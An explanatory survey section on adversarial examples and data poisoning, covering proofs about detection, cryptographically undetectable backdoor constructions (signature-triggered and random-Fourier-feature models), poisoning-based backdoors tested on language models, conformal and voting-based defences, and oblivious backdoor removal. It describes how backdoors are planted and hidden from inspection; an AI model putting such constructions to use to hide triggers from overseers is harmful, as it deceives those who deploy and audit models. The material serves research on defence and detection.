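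### How visible are stronger attacks?

The detection rates above are for detectors published between 2017 and 2020, so they don't show how often a detector built in 2026 would catch an attacker who doesn't know about it. Some recent work on transfer attacks examines the related question of how much the altered images differ in appearance from the originals.

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks at the same limit on perturbation size, often 16/255. At a fixed limit, attacks that fool more models also produce worse-looking images. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that this comparison is misleading. They varied the limit from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks with the same success rate. The stronger attacks then produced better-looking images by almost every measure, because they could reach that success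 rate under a tighter limit.

They also traced much of the visible damage to colour values that the attack had pushed all the way to the limit, which produces coloured speckle. The limit treats all permitted changes as equally good, so the attacker has no reason to avoid this. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on the largest change:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y) - \lambda \max_j |\delta_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon.$$

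Dai and colleagues added a penalty term to make the changes less visible. With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, the penalty improved two measures of image quality by 17% and 14% on average, without lowering the success rate. This is again a one-level attack.

The measures are computed estimates of image quality, so a detector may still catch an image that scores well. SAGE, for example, caught clean-label poisons of a kind that people mostly miss.

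## What can be proved about detection

The detection rates in the earlier sections come from experiments, and a new attack or detector could change any of them. Proofs last longer. Three results about detection can all be true, although they seem to contradict one another, because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender knows. The first shows that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, which nobody knows how to do well. The second shows that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. The third shows that poison strong enough to work is always detectable.

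### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) compares robust classifiers with robust detectors, which one would expect to be easier to build because a detector may reject an input instead of labelling it. A classifier must label every input, and it is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it correctly labels every input within $\varepsilon$ of that image. A detector is robust at $\varepsilon$ if it correctly labels the image itself and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within $\varepsilon$.

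Tramèr proves that a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ yields a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier runs the detector on the input and returns its label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.

Let $x$ be the original image and $\hat x$ the attacker's version, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted input $x'$ satisfies

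$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so the detector must label it correctly too.

Suppose the images lie on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. A detector answers "cat" up to 1 and "dog" from 9 upwards, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at a distance of 8, since moving the cat by 8 never produces an accepted dog. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where the detector accepts only inputs it labels "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

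Tramèr also proves the converse. If a classifier is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, then a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$ is robust at $\varepsilon$. So if computing time doesn't matter, robust detection and robust classification are equally hard, apart from the factor of two.

In practice the computing time does matter, because searching all the images within some distance is a hard optimisation problem. But the new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but the trained classifiers still make errors on new images.

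### Checking whether a claim is plausible

Tramèr used the proof to check the claims for 14 published detectors. One detector reportedly kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to half that length, 1.45, but the best known classifier managed only 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One MNIST detector supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often have swapped one digit for another.

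These claims are more likely to come from weak testing than to be true, since most of the detectors had faced only fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke many of them. The claims could still be true if a detector's designers made a breakthrough in classification without noticing, or if the unlimited search helps more than Tramèr expects. Defences with mathematical guarantees, which no attack can break, do fit the predicted factor of two. One classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255.

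The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover stickers or patches, whose size people usually measure by area. It also doesn't apply to clean-label poison, where the label is already right, so recovering it wouldn't tell the defender whether the image is harmful.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider attackers and defenders with unequal computing budgets, where one side has $S$ and the other has less than about $\sqrt{S}$. They prove that, for every classification task that a model can learn with slightly less than $\sqrt{S}$, at least one of two things exists. One is an attack with budget $S$ that makes every weaker defender err often, using inputs those defenders can hardly tell from natural ones. The other is a defence with budget $S$ that resists or notices every weaker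 attacker. The theorem doesn't establish which of these exists for a particular task, such as recognising photographs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any application by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

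A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs show that any efficient algorithm that could do so would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The specific problem depends on what the person checking the model can see.

Suppose first that the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. The company can add a routine to the model that checks digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored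 and original models differ. This construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. A bank that could read the weights might notice the routine, but it still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

Hiding a backdoor from a bank that can read all the weights takes a different construction, which works only for particular kinds of model. One of these, a network of random Fourier features, computes

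$$\operatorname{sign} \sum_i w_i \cos\!\big(2\pi (g_i^\top x + b_i)\big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and trains only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest company draws vectors that look normally distributed, but whose product $g_i^\top k$ with a secret vector $k$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and changes the model's answer.

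To detect the tampering, the bank would have to tell these vectors from normal ones without knowing $k$. This problem, called continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding a sparse direction planted in random data.

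Neither construction uses bi-level optimisation, because the company builds the backdoor directly. In the Fourier construction, the company uses the exact data and algorithm that the bank specified and tampers only with the random numbers, so there would be nothing for data sanitisation to remove.

The Fourier construction has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an application before and after the company alters it can subtract one from the other to get $k$. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, so having it gives the company little advantage.

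One backdoor construction works for deep networks if the first layer is random, frozen and compressing, and the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor key lets its holder change any input a lot while leaving the output almost the same. Honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell them apart. A defender with that much power could find pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output by brute force, but honest models contain such pairs too. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse-direction approach from single-layer networks to pre-trained classifiers with many layers.

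### What an attacker can't hide in the labels

An attacker who controls only the training data has less power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would not meet their standard of undetectability. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit for attackers who give the wrong labels or responses to triggered examples.

Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and this attacker trains the model on labelled examples of it. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the rule can be learned from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a cryptographic one would be, the attacker's training fails too.

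Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. A hard rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, and kept only the remainder after division by 1,024. Both sides scored about 50% on new sequences, which is chance, although the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on.

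The proof is about reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and the defender needs examples of triggers to start with. It also excludes training inputs that the attacker optimised using the secret rule, so it is still an open question whether an attacker could use bi-level optimisation to install a cryptographic backdoor. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has done so.

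### Poison that works leaves a trace

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on suspect data with one trained on data known to be clean. If the poison works, the two models should give different outputs on the inputs the attacker cares about.

To decide what counts as disagreement, they use conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels. A score measures how badly label $y$ fits input $x$ according to the model. The p-value $p(x, y)$ is the share of reference examples, counting the new one, that fit at least as badly. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a threshold:

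$$\Gamma^{\varepsilon}(x) = \{\,y : p(x, y) > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

If the new example and the reference examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, this set contains the right label with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

The conformal separability test computes a set of labels from each model and flags the input if the sets have no label in common. For example, it flags a road sign if the clean model's set contains "stop" and "give way" and the suspect model's set contains only "speed limit".

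When both datasets are clean, each prediction set omits the correct label with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The two sets can fail to overlap only if at least one of them omits it, so the false positive rate is at most $2\varepsilon$. Esfandiari and colleagues give a slightly lower bound, $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2$, but they assume that the two sets err independently, which is doubtful when both are for the same input. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the bounds are 30% and about 28%.

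The guarantee of detection follows almost directly from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. An attack is effective on an input if the suspect model's label set contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's set doesn't contain that label. The two sets then can't overlap, so the test must flag the input. An attack that leaves both the right label and the attacker's label in the suspect model's set may go unnoticed.

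Their experiment with a small patch on German road signs shows how much this matters. They used a threshold of 0.1.

| Share of training images poisoned | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 88% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 2% | 0% |
| 1% | 99.98% | 1% | 0% |

With 0.01% poison, the attack worked on 88% of triggered images and the test caught 73%, so at least about 15% of triggered images must have fooled the model without being flagged. On those images, the attack didn't meet the theorem's definition of an effective attack, though most people would call it effective.

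Esfandiari and colleagues also tried the test on Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, with 1.1% of the images poisoned, and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. At a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of the attacks and had a false positive rate of 3%. They present this result as a correction to the paper that introduced Witches' Brew. By their account, that paper suggested that supervision can detect flipped labels and visible patches, but not clean-label attacks that use bi-level optimisation.

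The result counts against such a sweeping claim, but the test flags the target image when someone submits it to the finished model and doesn't find the altered training images. SAGE is more direct evidence that those images are detectable, because it found about 480 of 500 after the defender had verified two.

The test also needs enough clean data to train a second model, and a defender who has that model could just use it. The comparison makes most sense when a trusted dataset has changed since somebody last checked it, the case Esfandiari and colleagues have in mind. They don't know how much clean data the test requires.

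### Why the results don't conflict

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | the input, within a set distance | a trained model | Has someone altered this input? |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | training, including its random numbers | the model's answers or all its weights | Does this model have a backdoor? |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | the training data | the suspect data and clean data | Do two models disagree about this input? |

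The bank in the loan example has neither an honestly trained model nor a triggered application. If it had both, it could expose the signature backdoor, because only the backdoored model would approve the application. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that the bank can't produce such an application itself.

Tramèr's result applies to detectors that must withstand every small change, including one that fools several models in the same way. Conformal separability would miss such a change, because both prediction sets would contain the same wrong label. Esfandiari and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by defining an attack as effective only if the clean model rules out the attacker's label.

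These proofs mostly don't cover optimised poison. The attacker doesn't control the random numbers that the Fourier backdoor needs, Kaneko's theorem excludes optimised inputs, and the conformal test needs clean data. None of the results shows whether a developer who has only the suspect dataset can find optimised poison in it.

### Limiting the damage by voting

A defender can also skip detection and limit what a given number of poisoned examples can do. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, build on an earlier defence called Deep Partition Aggregation. The developer splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Each altered example affects only one group, so $k$ of them can change at most $k$ votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leading answer and give one to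 its rival, so the result is safe if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the top two answers. If 70 of 100 models vote "dog" and 20 vote "bird", the lead is 50 and no set of 24 altered examples can change the answer, however the attacker made them.

The drawback is that each model is trained on little data. Guaranteeing an answer against 500 altered images in CIFAR-10, the share used in many clean-label attacks, would require the winning class to lead by 1,001 votes. That takes at least 1,001 models, each trained on about 50 images.

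A guarantee for text has to be defined more carefully, because each token a language model writes affects the ones after it and many changes to a text are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful output.

Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 50, 30 and 15 votes going to three harmless tokens and 5 to a harmful one. The lead of 20 guarantees stability against 9 altered examples. But to put the harmful token ahead, the attacker must take votes from both leading tokens. Moving 23 votes gives the harmful token 28, while another token still has at least 29. Moving 24 can make it win by 29 to 28, so validity holds against 23 altered examples. A harmful phrase is at least as hard to produce as its hardest token, since every token in it must win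 its own vote.

With this method, Ghitu and Wicker guaranteed the validity of an AI agent's calls to outside tools when an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they guaranteed stability over eight tokens. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. But running all the models for every token is slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes generation faster but weakens the guarantees.

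### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without detecting them, much as washing one's hands removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it.

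The newer method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, one picks a random $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so if one repeats this many times with new values of $u$, the most common result is very likely to be correct, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

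Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do something similar for a model that predicts a number, provided the true values are close to a linear function of the input. To get a prediction at $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both and extrapolates linearly from its outputs to $x^*$. If the model returns 6 at 2 and 15 at 5, the prediction at 7 is 21, whatever the model would have returned at 7. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the predictions.

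The hard part is choosing the points so that each one, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. An accurate model is then right at most of the points, and the attacker can't corrupt many of its answers there without lowering its accuracy, which the defender can measure. Randomised smoothing, an older method that averages the model's answers close to $x^*$, lacks this protection because an attacker can corrupt all the answers in that neighbourhood. The new method's guarantee doesn't depend on how the backdoor got into the model, so it covers optimised poison as well as the cryptographic constructions.

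The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, but small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the number of features. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to polynomials. For some other functions, including shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. All these guarantees depend on the true labels having a known, simple mathematical form. Nobody has shown that recognising a dog in a photograph is a task of this kind, so the guarantees don't yet cover image classifiers.
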